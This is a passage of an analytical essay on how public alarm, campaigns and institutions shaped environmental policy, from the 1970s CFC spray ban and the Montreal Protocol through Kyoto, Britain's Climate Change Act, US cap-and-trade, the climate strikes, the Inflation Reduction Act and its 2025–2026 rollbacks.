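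Western Europeans faced the same danger but were much less worried about it, and their governments settled for voluntary codes. This comparison is better evidence that alarm affected policy than the order of events in the United States is. But commercial interests could also explain the difference, because CFC exports mattered to the British economy and the British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's biggest producers.

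The American ban did not lead quickly to a treaty. The Reagan administration was sceptical at first, and in 1982 members of the American delegation said they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to ban CFC sprays too, which would cost Americans almost nothing because their own ban was already in place. European governments refused.

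In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. The "ozone hole", which grew to the size of the United States, drew wide public attention. It also impressed officials and companies directly, so it did not affect policy only through public alarm. Scientists were still establishing the cause of the hole when governments signed the protocol. In 1988 a panel set up by NASA confirmed that CFCs were the main cause.

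Industry changed its position in 1986, when DuPont backed an international limit on CFCs. A few large companies dominated the business, and DuPont had a quarter of the world market in the late 1970s, according to Dialogue Earth. DuPont had identified a replacement, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. CFCs were not especially profitable, and a worldwide limit would create a market for substitutes in which American companies expected to do well. The 1978 ban had also left them with less CFC business to protect. The consumer alarm of the 1970s may therefore have helped the treaty a decade later by reducing what the companies stood to lose.

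Reagan's officials still disagreed about how far to go. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action, but Sunstein thinks a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers settled the argument. It found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controlling CFCs. The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion. It estimated that Americans would have gained $1,373 billion even if no other country had acted. The EPA may have wanted to make the treaty look good, but the benefits would still have exceeded the costs if its numbers had been wrong by a factor of ten.

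The treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and gave developing countries ten more years before their cuts began. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, it also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, to prevent producers from moving there. The restriction made joining more attractive as more countries joined. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely. By the time Sunstein wrote, global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%, and one forecast showed ozone returning to its natural level by 2068.

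Public alarm explains the American spray can ban well, but it explains the treaty less well, since public opinion had little to do with the stalemate of the early 1980s or DuPont's CFC substitutes. The economists' case for the treaty was still tied to what had frightened people, because most of the benefits they counted were avoided cancers. As with strontium-90 in milk, people feared for their own health, and governments could remove most of the danger without asking much of the public.

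### Why climate change was harder

On 23 June 1988, during a heatwave and drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident the world was warming and that this was not a chance variation. His testimony made front pages and turned global warming into a political issue in the United States. That December, the UN General Assembly called climate change a "common concern of mankind".

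In 1992 more than 180 countries, including the United States, signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. They promised to prevent dangerous interference with the climate and to report their emissions. The treaty set no binding limits on emissions because the United States had strongly resisted them. In terms of the three steps of policy change, governments adopted the convention and kept it in force, but it required very little of them.

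The parties agreed in 1995 to negotiate limits for industrialised countries. In July 1997, before they had finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The senators asked President Bill Clinton not to sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period. Sunstein points out that even the Montreal Protocol would not have met the second condition.

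The Byrd–Hagel resolution was not binding, but ratifying a treaty would take two thirds of the Senate. That December, Clinton's negotiators nevertheless agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which required the United States to cut its emissions to 7% below their 1990 level by 2008 to 2012. Clinton signed it in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol came into force without the United States in 2005 and placed no limits on China or India.

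Many countries that accepted emissions limits had little to give up. Russia promised to stay at its 1990 level when its emissions were already 30% below it, and it could sell the difference. Germany promised an 8% cut after the collapse of East German industry had already reduced its emissions by 10%. Britain also promised 8% and had already cut 5%. The United States faced the most expensive cuts, so its refusal is weaker evidence than it seems that Americans cared less about the environment than Europeans did. In the ozone talks, Britain had an industry to protect, and it resisted limits while the United States pushed for them.

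Estimates of the American cost varied widely. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration expected the average family's energy bill to rise by $70 to $110 a year. An industry-funded study predicted a loss of $2,700 per household and 2.4 million jobs, which Sunstein considers wildly inflated. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, whose work he prefers, put the most likely total at $325 billion, within a range of $91 billion to $852 billion. The $325 billion figure is about fifteen times the EPA's estimate for CFCs, before adjusting for inflation. The benefits to Americans were smaller and would arrive later.

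Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer, objects that cost-benefit analysis can't be meaningfully applied to climate change. He also emphasises that far more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, so the remedies have to be much broader (Magraw, 2008). The first objection doesn't undermine Sunstein's argument, which depends only on what politicians believed about the costs at the time. The second supports his conclusion. A few companies made CFCs and could sell something else, but nearly every business and household in 1997 burned coal, oil or gas, or used electricity generated from them. DuPont had supported the ozone treaty, while American industry mostly fought Kyoto. According to a 2010 article in The Foreign Service Journal, the Clinton administration tried to create domestic policy through an international negotiation, which usually fails.

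The 95–0 vote shows that public alarm was putting little electoral pressure on senators nine years after Hansen's testimony. Many of them said they wanted action on climate change, but none voted against the Byrd-Hagel resolution.

### The Big Ask

Britain's Labour government also struggled to cut emissions as it had promised. It had set a target of reducing carbon dioxide emissions by 20% between 1990 and 2010, but by 2004 was likely to miss it. Emissions had fallen in the 1990s, mainly because power companies replaced coal with gas, but had then stopped falling. Ministers were nervous about doing more after hauliers and farmers angry about fuel prices blocked supplies in September 2000 until petrol stations ran dry.

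Late in 2004, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, campaigners at the environmental group Friends of the Earth, discussed the government's emissions targets. Worthington thought they were the wrong kind. In *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, Carter and Childs quote her complaint that a country could take "a really wiggly path" to a target, claim success, and then let emissions rise again.

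Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so total emissions over many years matter more than emissions in any one year. Suppose two countries each emit 100 units a year and promise to reach 80 in ten years. The first cuts two units every year and emits 890 units over the decade. The second stays at 100 for nine years, then drops to 80, and emits 980. Both meet the target, but the second emits 10% more. Worthington's solution was a series of carbon budgets running to 2050, each a legal limit on total emissions over a period of years.

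Williams wrote a two-page draft bill requiring emissions to fall by 3% every year, with annual reports to Parliament and cuts to ministers' pay if they repeatedly missed the target. In April 2005 three MPs, one from each main party, introduced it in the House of Commons. The following month Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, its campaign for the bill, with Thom Yorke, the singer of Radiohead. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, told a television interviewer that Britain didn't need such a law.

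The group did not say how the government should reduce emissions. It even avoided rejecting nuclear power, because a political row over it could have distracted from the campaign. It asked people to lobby their own MPs, who would then put pressure on party leaders. In one month of 2006, constituents contacted nearly all of the 646 MPs. By that October, 412 had signed a parliamentary motion supporting the law, according to Friends of the Earth's *The Big Ask*. Only three earlier motions had passed 400 signatures. One signatory was the Conservative Mike Penning, whose website ran a statement headed *Local MP supports 'The Big Ask' to tackle climate change* (2006).

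Nearly 200,000 people contacted their MPs during the campaign, about one person in 300, or roughly 300 in each constituency. MPs notice 300 letters, but this was organised lobbying by a committed minority. A poll released at the launch found that 73% of the public thought the government was doing too little about climate change. It measured what people said when asked, and Carter and Childs themselves describe the environment as an issue of low salience at the time.

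Competition between the parties created an opportunity for the campaign. David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005 and used the environment to soften his party's image. Chancellor Gordon Brown, who hoped to be the next prime minister, invited environmental groups to Downing Street that month. In September 2006 Cameron endorsed the Big Ask and the Conservatives published their own climate bill. Labour could no longer oppose a law without looking less green than the Conservatives, and in November the government announced it would introduce one.

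Campaigners and MPs then spent two years strengthening the government's draft, which aimed for a 60% cut by 2050. In the UK Parliament motion *Climate Change Bill* (2007), MPs objected that if every developed country followed the bill, the world would still warm by well over two degrees. The motion attracted 260 signatures, five of them later withdrawn. More than 80 Labour MPs backed amendments for an 80% target and for including aviation and shipping. In October 2008 the government's new advisory committee recommended 80%, and ministers accepted it nine days later. MPs approved the bill on 28 October with almost no opposition.

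The Climate Change Act set a legally binding target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. It required the government to set five-year carbon budgets, and the independent Committee on Climate Change to advise on them and report on progress. Friends of the Earth had wanted compulsory cuts every year but settled for five-year budgets with annual milestones. The Act also included no pay penalty for ministers. Even so, it was very close to what the campaigners had asked for, and much closer than the 1963 test ban had been to SANE's demands.

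Carter and Childs conclude that Friends of the Earth played a critical role. Childs helped run the campaign, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but good evidence supports it. The government rejected the idea in 2005 and adopted it eighteen months later. David Miliband, Beckett's successor, publicly credited the group. The act's design also resembles Worthington's proposal, and she later joined the officials who drafted the government's version.

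Britain would probably have adopted some kind of climate policy without the Big Ask campaign. Cameron might have taken up the environment anyway, and Tony Blair had already made climate change a priority for Britain's presidency of the G8 group of rich countries. The campaign probably had the most influence on the kind of law Britain passed and how strict it was. It also benefited from postponing arguments about cost. MPs could vote for an 80% cut in emissions without deciding whose fuel or electricity would become more expensive, so the drivers who had blockaded petrol supplies in 2000 had nothing specific to oppose. Some energy companies supported annual targets because they wanted certainty before investing.

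### "An Inconvenient Truth" and the American bill

Former US vice president Al Gore tried to raise the alarm with *An Inconvenient Truth*, a documentary about global warming released in spring 2006. It won an Academy Award in February 2007, the same month that the UN's panel of climate scientists called the planet's warming "unequivocal". In March 2007 Gallup found that 41% of Americans worried "a great deal" about global warming, up from 26% three years earlier.

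The film can't explain most of that increase, because the figure had already reached 36% in March 2006, before the film's general release. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) cites an index combining many polls, which shows concern falling from the middle of 2007, before the recession began. The sociologists who built the index found that severe weather and science news had no significant effect on concern. Statements and votes by politicians mattered most, with Democrats raising concern and Republicans lowering it.

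Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, also blames conservative media for the decline. Fox News broadcast 39 stories about climate change in 2006 and 190 in 2007, and from February 2007 it mostly presented the science as a hoax or an excuse for left-wing policies. Republicans became more sceptical over the same period. They may have been influenced by their party's politicians as well as by television, but Gore's success clearly provoked opposition as well as winning support.

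Environmental groups and large companies had meanwhile formed the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to write a law they could both accept. They favoured cap and trade, in which the government sets a falling limit on emissions and issues allowances for that amount. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare allowances to those that can't. A similar system had reduced acid rain in the 1990s for less than expected. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, had sponsored two cap-and-trade bills, and his opponent, Barack Obama, also supported cap and trade.

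In June 2009 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 to pass a cap-and-trade bill by Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, both Democrats. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it. That summer supporters of the Tea Party, a new conservative protest movement, confronted members of Congress at public meetings. Opponents called the bill "cap and tax" and claimed it would cost a family up to $3,100 a year. Repeated attempts to assemble a Senate majority failed, and in July 2010 Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up without holding a vote.

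### Skocpol and her critics

Skocpol's explanation begins with USCAP's strategy of negotiating the details in private and relying on business leaders to bring Republican votes (Harvard Magazine, *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight global warming*, 2013). The companies could bargain for favourable terms inside the coalition while their trade associations lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups had no such alternative and kept making concessions. When the Republicans refused to support the bill, USCAP had no other source of votes.

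Supporters spent heavily on persuasion. Gore's organisation had a budget of $80 million to $100 million a year, and another campaign spent about $50 million on advertising and hired 200 organisers. But the advertisements referred vaguely to green jobs and energy independence. In a poll just before the House vote, only 24% of Americans said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

Skocpol compares this with the campaign for Obama's health insurance law, which passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, spent $47 million over two years. It used much of that to connect local organisations that could lobby members of Congress in their own districts, and the climate bill had no equivalent network. When Democrats lost a crucial Senate seat in January 2010 and many wanted to abandon the health bill, these groups kept pressing for it.

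The other cause she gives is the Republican Party's move to the right. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress on how often they vote its way. The average gap between the parties' scores grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010, much faster than the gap between their voters. By 2009, Republicans who compromised on climate risked losing their next primary to a more conservative candidate. The moderates USCAP was looking for had changed their minds or were afraid to act.

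Many environmentalists blame the recession instead. Skocpol replies that Congress passed the health law in the same recession, and that the House passed the climate bill in the middle of it. This shows that the recession did not make major reform impossible. But a recession could hurt a climate bill's chances more, because the bill would raise energy prices, while the health law offered many families a subsidy.

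The Senate's filibuster rule is a stronger explanation. A minority can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed. An earlier cap-and-trade bill got 48 votes to 36 in 2008, and its supporters said six absent senators also backed it. If they were right, it could have passed by a simple majority. Skocpol accepts that the 60-vote rule and opposition from Democrats in coal and oil states together make the 2010 defeat unsurprising. But the rule doesn't explain why Republican support disappeared.

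Others say Obama should have put climate before health care or fought harder in the Senate. Skocpol found that health campaigners made the same complaint, though their bill passed. The White House helped find the last votes for Waxman–Markey in the House, and the climate bill moved faster than the health bill for much of 2009. When campaigners asked for more help, Rahm Emanuel, Obama's chief of staff, told them "to get me some Republicans". It is hard to see which Republicans a more active president could have won over.

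That is also a problem for Skocpol's argument about local organisation. The health campaigners succeeded by keeping Democrats in line, and the health law passed the Senate without any Republican votes. The climate bill needed Republican votes to replace those of coal-state Democrats. A network of unions and community groups might have persuaded some of those Democrats, but it had little influence over Republicans who feared conservative primary voters. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* treats the radicalisation of the conservative movement as the root cause of the failure and says that many people besides environmentalists failed to see it coming. Skocpol's evidence supports that explanation more strongly than the claim that better organising would have saved the bill in 2010.

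The campaigner Bill McKibben objects that passing a bill is at best half of the work. In Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, he argues that partial reform helped in health care, but that a small carbon price would no longer do enough about the climate. He is right that a weak law can leave most of the danger in place, but it can also be strengthened later if its framework survives. British MPs raised their target for emissions cuts from 60% to 80% before they passed the act, and in 2019 Parliament raised it to net zero.

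## 2014 to 2026: climate strikes, new laws and their repeal

After the American climate bill failed, campaigners set out to build the mass support it had lacked. McKibben's group, 350.org, helped organise the People's Climate March in New York on 21 September 2014, two days before a UN summit of national leaders. Organisers counted more than 300,000 people. The march had no list of demands against which to judge the leaders' response.

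In December 2015 nearly 200 governments adopted the Paris Agreement, which aimed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Under the agreement each country chooses its own emissions target, reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years, but it has no legal duty to hit the target. The US Senate influenced this design more than the march did. American negotiators remembered the Senate's 95–0 vote before Kyoto and wanted a treaty that President Obama could join without the Senate's approval. Obama and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had also announced targets together in November 2014, which weakened the old complaint that China was doing nothing. Their officials had begun work on that deal months before the march.

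### The wave of 2018 and 2019

In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, aged 15, began missing school to sit outside the Swedish parliament with a sign. Pupils elsewhere copied her, mostly on Fridays, and the movement became known as Fridays for Future. They wanted governments to keep the promises they had made in Paris. In Germany about 50,000 people had joined by late January 2019, and an estimated 300,000 took part in the first global strike on 15 March. On 20 September organisers counted 1.4 million protesters there, about one in sixty of the population.

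Extinction Rebellion, a British group founded in 2018, used civil disobedience to demand that Britain cut its net emissions to zero by 2025. In April 2019 its supporters blocked Waterloo Bridge and other places in central London for more than a week, and police made over 1,000 arrests. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports that British newspapers mentioned the group more than 4,000 times that month. In the United States, the Sunrise Movement, a youth group, occupied the office of the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi in November 2018 to demand a "Green New Deal".

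Public concern about the environment rose fastest in Germany, where the share of people who named environmental protection among the country's most pressing problems went from around 10% to almost 60% during 2019, according to *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement* (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2024). Concern about climate change had stayed around 4% between 2000 and 2018. For a few months in 2019, most Germans considered the environment one of the country's most pressing problems, whereas the American freeze campaign had broad support from people who seldom thought about it.

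The strikes were not the only possible cause. Germany had a severe drought in 2018, and that October the UN's climate panel published an alarming report on 1.5°C of warming. Either could have both worried adults and brought pupils onto the streets. The change was smaller in Britain, where about a quarter of people put the environment among the three biggest issues in mid-2019. In the United States only a few per cent called it the most important problem.

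### Britain: ministers had already asked

In June 2019 Britain became the first large economy to make net zero a legal duty. The law requires that by 2050 the country remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits. The order of events makes the law look like a success for the campaigners. Extinction Rebellion blocked roads in London in April, and on 1 May the House of Commons declared a climate emergency. The motion came from Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, who pointed to an "unprecedented upsurge of climate activism". On 2 May the Committee on Climate Change recommended net zero by 2050. Prime Minister Theresa May announced the target on 12 June, and it became law before the end of the month.

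But ministers had asked the committee for this advice in October 2018, a week after the UN panel's report. Extinction Rebellion launched about two weeks later, and large school strikes did not reach Britain until February 2019. The Climate Change Act of 2008 also made the change easy by letting ministers raise the target by order instead of a new act. The committee expected net zero to cost 1% to 2% of national income in 2050, roughly what Parliament had already accepted for the 80% target. May had announced her resignation and wanted a legacy. MPs approved the order without a vote.

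The protests may have affected the timing. The Treasury warned that the target could cost £1 trillion, and a government preoccupied with Brexit could easily have left the decision to May's successor. Delay would have been harder in the weeks after the London blockades. Britain would probably have adopted the target within a few years anyway. The date was also 25 years later than Extinction Rebellion had demanded.

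### Germany: the court asked for less than politicians gave

*Social tipping processes for sustainability* (2020) plots the German strikes against polls in which the Greens drew level with the conservatives in the second half of 2019. It also notes that Germany introduced its first federal climate law, which required a cut of about 55% in emissions by 2030. Here too, the governing parties had already agreed in March 2018 to pass a climate law, five months before Thunberg's first strike.

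The German cabinet agreed its climate package on 20 September 2019, while the largest strike took place outside. It proposed a carbon price of €10 a tonne on petrol and heating fuel, which the strikers considered far too low. The Greens used their influence in the upper house, which they held through state governments, to get the starting price raised to €25. Most of those state coalitions had formed before the strikes began, but the Greens' popularity probably helped them in the negotiations.

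Several groups of citizens, including Luisa Neubauer, the best-known German strike organiser, challenged the law in Germany's Constitutional Court. In a ruling published in April 2021, the court found part of the law unconstitutional. It reasoned that the constitution obliges the state to protect the climate, and that only a finite amount of carbon can be emitted if warming is to be limited. The law would have let Germany use up most of its share by 2030 without specifying what would happen next. Young people would then have faced drastic restrictions on their freedom, so the court told parliament to plan the cuts after 2030 in more detail.

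The Loop's *Five years of Fridays for Future* lists the ruling among the things that followed the protests. The evidence that the protests influenced it is thin, because judges do not need votes and one of the complaints dated from 2018, before the strikes had spread across Germany. The court did not order a tougher target for 2030, but within weeks the government proposed raising the 2030 emissions cut from 55% to 65% and bringing climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. Parliament passed the changes in June. The Greens had led several polls that spring and there was an election in September, so fear of losing voters explains the extra cuts better than the judgment does.

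### Votes and tweets

Fabel and colleagues tested whether the strikes had swayed those voters. They collected the places and dates of 3,906 climate protests in 2019, then used mobile phone records to estimate how many people travelled to them from each county. This let them count protesters where they lived and voted instead of where they marched. They compared counties in the same state by how much the Greens' vote had changed since the previous election, using European, state and federal elections up to 2021.

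The Greens gained an extra 0.76 percentage points where participation was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much counties typically differed). An existing shift towards the Greens in some counties could explain both the protests and the votes, so Fabel and colleagues also used rainfall data. Rain on 15 March 2019 kept some people away from the first global strike, and fewer people from the wetter counties went to later protests. If rain that day could affect an election only by reducing protest, the difference in Green votes between wetter and drier counties can be used to estimate the effect of protest. This method gave a gain of 0.43 points, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.85. A simpler version of the test gave a much larger but statistically insignificant result, so the rainfall evidence supports an effect, but the result depends on the version used.

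Strikers too young to vote may have persuaded their parents. In a separate survey, only people living with children became more likely to say they would switch to the Greens as local protest increased. Maria Waldinger, one of the researchers, concluded that "Fridays for Future clearly led to political 'climate change'", according to Clean Energy Wire. In the paper, she and her colleagues were more cautious, writing that the same protests might not have had the same results elsewhere, for example in a country without proportional representation. However, Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha (2024) found a similar gain for Green parties across Europe in the 2019 European elections.

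A comparison between counties can't detect any effect the strikes had equally across the country, for example through Thunberg's television appearances. Vote share also doesn't show what parties do with their votes. The Greens did not join the federal government until December 2021, after parliament had passed the climate law and strengthened it, so the strikes could have influenced those decisions only by frightening the parties already in power.

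The Greens' seats mattered in March 2025, when the parties negotiating the next government needed their votes in the outgoing parliament to change the constitution's borrowing rules. In return, the Greens obtained €100 billion for climate spending and a reference in the constitution to climate neutrality by 2045. The strikes contributed only a few tenths of a percentage point to the Green vote, but a study of laws passed in 2019 would miss this route from protest to policy.

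Between June 2017 and December 2019, British MPs each posted an average of about 0.11 more climate tweets than usual around the time of a school strike in their constituency. This estimate, based on the records of 553 MPs, accounts for each MP's habits and for how much all MPs were discussing climate that week. Local strikes had no detectable effect on what MPs said in the House of Commons, even on its next sitting day. Britain was a favourable place to look for such effects because all the main parties supported climate action and each MP depends on one local area.

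A tweet takes an MP almost no effort and doesn't commit the government to anything. Like the German comparison, these figures can't show any national effect. Mentions of climate change in the Commons rose from about one a day in 2017 and 2018 to 3.6 a day in 2019. The strikes or the UN report may have caused much of that increase, and comparing constituencies can't show which.

### Blocking roads

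Just Stop Oil, founded in 2022, took Extinction Rebellion's tactics further with far fewer people. It wanted the British government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Its members threw soup at the glass over a Van Gogh painting and interrupted Wimbledon. In November 2022, they climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, for most of a week.

Social Change Lab knew about the motorway protest in advance and had the pollster YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after it. Support for Friends of the Earth, the moderate group behind the Big Ask, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise was greatest among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect, in which an extreme group makes a moderate one look more reasonable. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) published the results in *Radical Climate Protests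 Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

Support for climate policies also rose, probably because a UN climate conference took place during the same fortnight. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil did not explain the rise, since its link with policy support was slightly negative and could have been due to chance. The survey is therefore evidence that people felt warmer towards a charity, but not that they wanted more climate policy as a result.

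Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether such protests reduce support for climate action. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found that reading about extreme actions lowered support for the activists and for measures such as a carbon tax, and that moderate groups did not benefit. The experiments reported in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), on 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, found that extreme tactics turned people against the activists but not against climate action. In both cases people reacted to written or staged descriptions, so the experiments did not test the effects of years of news coverage or of personal disruption such as a missed hospital appointment.

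Berglund and colleagues studied three years of newspaper coverage of Just Stop Oil. Newspapers filed the stories mostly under civil unrest and crime, and almost as many under tennis as under climate change. The Daily Mail used the term "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles on the group over two years. The researchers conclude that the group did not turn the public against net zero, and that it made politicians address the question of new oil and gas licences.

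Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, because the Labour government elected the previous year had promised to issue no new oil and gas licences. Labour had made the promise in 2023, when the group was at its most visible, but environmental groups and energy experts had also been pressing for it. The clearest legal result of the road blockades, however, was the laws Parliament passed in 2022 and 2023, which gave the police more power over disruptive protests and created new offences. In July 2024 a judge sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison.

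### From the Green New Deal to the Inflation Reduction Act

Sunrise tried to influence a political party instead of the general public. In February 2019 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Edward Markey, whose cap-and-trade bill had failed in 2010, introduced a non-binding Green New Deal resolution. It called for a ten-year national programme of clean energy, public investment and guaranteed jobs. When the Republican leader forced a vote on starting debate, no senator voted in favour, and most Democrats answered "present" in protest at the tactic.

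Sunrise had more influence on the contest to become the Democratic candidate for president. It gave Joe Biden's first climate plan an F. After Biden won the nomination in 2020, he put Varshini Prakash, the group's leader, on a panel that rewrote his policies, and in July he proposed spending $2 trillion and making electricity carbon-free by 2035. This is good evidence of influence, because Biden's plan changed after the activists criticised it and they took part in the revision. But they were influential because Biden needed young left-wing voters to turn out, which is different from alarm across the whole country.

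The Senate elected in 2020 was split 50–50, with Vice President Kamala Harris able to break ties. Democrats could avoid the filibuster through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to taxes and spending. That limit favoured subsidies over regulations. Reconciliation would also have allowed a carbon tax, but Democrats remembered how opponents had attacked "cap and tax", and supporters of the Green New Deal preferred to talk about investment and jobs. Subsidies spread the cost across the federal budget, so households were not billed for them directly.

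The Democrats needed every one of their votes, including that of Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state. In 2021 he blocked a plan to reward electricity companies for adding clean power and fine those that did not. That December he rejected the whole package. Sunrise and other groups protested outside his houseboat in Washington, without apparent effect. He refused again in mid-July 2022, but two weeks later he announced that he and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, had agreed on a smaller bill.

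The Inflation Reduction Act passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50, and Biden signed it on 16 August. It offered about $370 billion over ten years, mostly as tax credits for wind and solar power, batteries, electric cars and the factories that make them. Manchin obtained guaranteed sales of oil and gas leases in return. Independent modellers expected American emissions in 2030 to be about 40% below their 2005 level, compared with roughly 30% without the act.

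The climate movement probably made climate a larger part of Biden's programme and helped to replace carbon pricing with subsidies, but it had little visible influence on whether the Inflation Reduction Act passed. The law would have failed if Republicans had held one more Senate seat or if Manchin had refused a third time, and people would now cite the same marches and sit-ins as a failure. Democrats won their Senate majority in two Georgia elections in January 2021, in which climate change was a minor issue.

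### Repeal in Washington

Supporters hoped that Republicans would defend the subsidies to protect jobs, since most of the new factories went to districts that elected Republicans. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking their leaders to keep the energy credits. But nearly all of them then voted for President Trump's tax law, signed on 4 July 2025, which cut many of those credits.

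The law ended tax credits for buyers of electric cars that September and for home solar panels at the end of the year. Wind and solar projects had to start construction by July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027 to qualify. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and battery storage survived, with new limits on Chinese suppliers. Republicans passed the law through reconciliation, again by 51 votes to 50 in the Senate. The government had begun carrying out the largest American climate law, but Congress voted to end much of it less than three years after it was adopted.

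On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 "endangerment finding" along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. The finding was the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, and it gave the agency the authority to limit emissions from vehicles. It followed a 2007 Supreme Court ruling that these gases were air pollutants, in a case that states and environmental groups had brought.

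The EPA argued mainly that Congress had never given it the power to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. Mondaq's *9 Questions About EPA's Rescission Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* explains that the agency did not base the repeal on a claim that the science was wrong. It also called American vehicle standards "futile" because they would make no material difference to the global climate. The agency received more than 570,000 comments on its proposal. It left the rules for power plants alone for the time being, but Mondaq's *EPA Rescinds The Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* predicts that those will be repealed too, because they had the same legal basis.

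Seventeen health and environmental groups sued within a week, and 24 states followed in March. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That?, reports that the court had not set a timetable for the main arguments by mid-August and blames the challengers for the delay. If the courts uphold the EPA's reading of the law, a future president would need an act of Congress to restore the finding.

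The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and the country rejoined under Biden three months later. The second took effect on 27 January 2026, and that month Trump also said the country would leave the 1992 framework convention. No other country has left the Paris Agreement. Its weak obligations made it easy to join and also make it easy to stay in.

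### Weaker laws in Europe

European laws have lasted longer. Britain's net-zero target is still in force, but the cross-party agreement behind it has ended. In October 2025 the Conservatives, who had set the target, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if they returned to office. Germany kept its goals for 2030 and 2045 but in 2024 relaxed the rule that made each ministry correct its own excess emissions every year.

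The European Union has a legal target of climate neutrality by 2050. In December 2025 its negotiators agreed on a 90% cut in emissions by 2040, of which five percentage points could come from paying for reductions abroad. They also postponed a carbon price on heating and road fuel from 2027 to 2028. The European Commission proposed letting manufacturers sell some petrol and diesel cars after 2035, when sales were supposed to end.

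Institutions explain part of the difference from the United States. European targets are set in separate climate laws backed by expert bodies and courts, and changing EU law requires many governments to agree. The American subsidies were added to the tax code by a majority of one and could be removed the same way. In Europe too, public attention had shifted from climate to the pandemic, energy prices and migration. Governments responded by weakening the measures people would notice in their heating or their cars, but mostly kept the long-term targets.

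### Policies, prices and emissions

Even a law that lasts may do little to reduce the danger. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) examined about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. They first searched each country's buildings, electricity, industry and transport sectors for sudden falls in emissions that economic growth, population, weather and trends in similar countries couldn't explain. Then they checked which policies had changed within about two years of each fall.

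The researchers found 69 large falls in emissions, averaging 19%, and could match 63 of them to at least one policy. Those 63 falls totalled between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most of the falls matched two or more policies, and the method can't detect small or gradual effects, so the result doesn't show that only 63 of the 1,500 policies worked. But a government can evidently pass many climate measures without any sharp drop in emissions.

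Most policies did better in combination. Bans on fossil fuel heating and similar measures in buildings cut emissions by about 13% when governments used them alone and 32% as part of a mix. Taxes and carbon prices were the main exception and often worked alone, although the OECD's *What works* (2025) notes that prices in developing countries were sometimes too low to reduce emissions from electricity. In the electricity sector of rich countries, Stechemesser and colleagues found no case in which subsidies alone produced a large fall. This raises doubts about the Inflation Reduction Act, which relied on subsidies because carbon pricing had been politically impossible. Their emissions data stop in 2020, though, so they can't show how the act performed.

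Britain has one of the best-documented successes. Emissions from its power stations fell sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the government set a minimum carbon price for electricity producers in 2013. The government was also subsidising renewable power, tightening pollution rules and planning to close coal plants. Campaigners had won the 2008 act, but no mass protest demanded a minimum carbon price. The Treasury chose it years before the school strikes, and few people outside the energy industry had heard of it.

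The other major cause of lower emissions is cheaper technology. The prices of solar panels and battery packs have each fallen by about 90% since 2010, so many companies and households now buy them to save money. Stechemesser's method would mostly not detect this effect, because a price that falls everywhere also lowers emissions in the comparison countries. Cheap solar power hasn't been enough by itself to lower global emissions from fossil fuels, which reached another record in 2025, partly because demand for energy is still growing.

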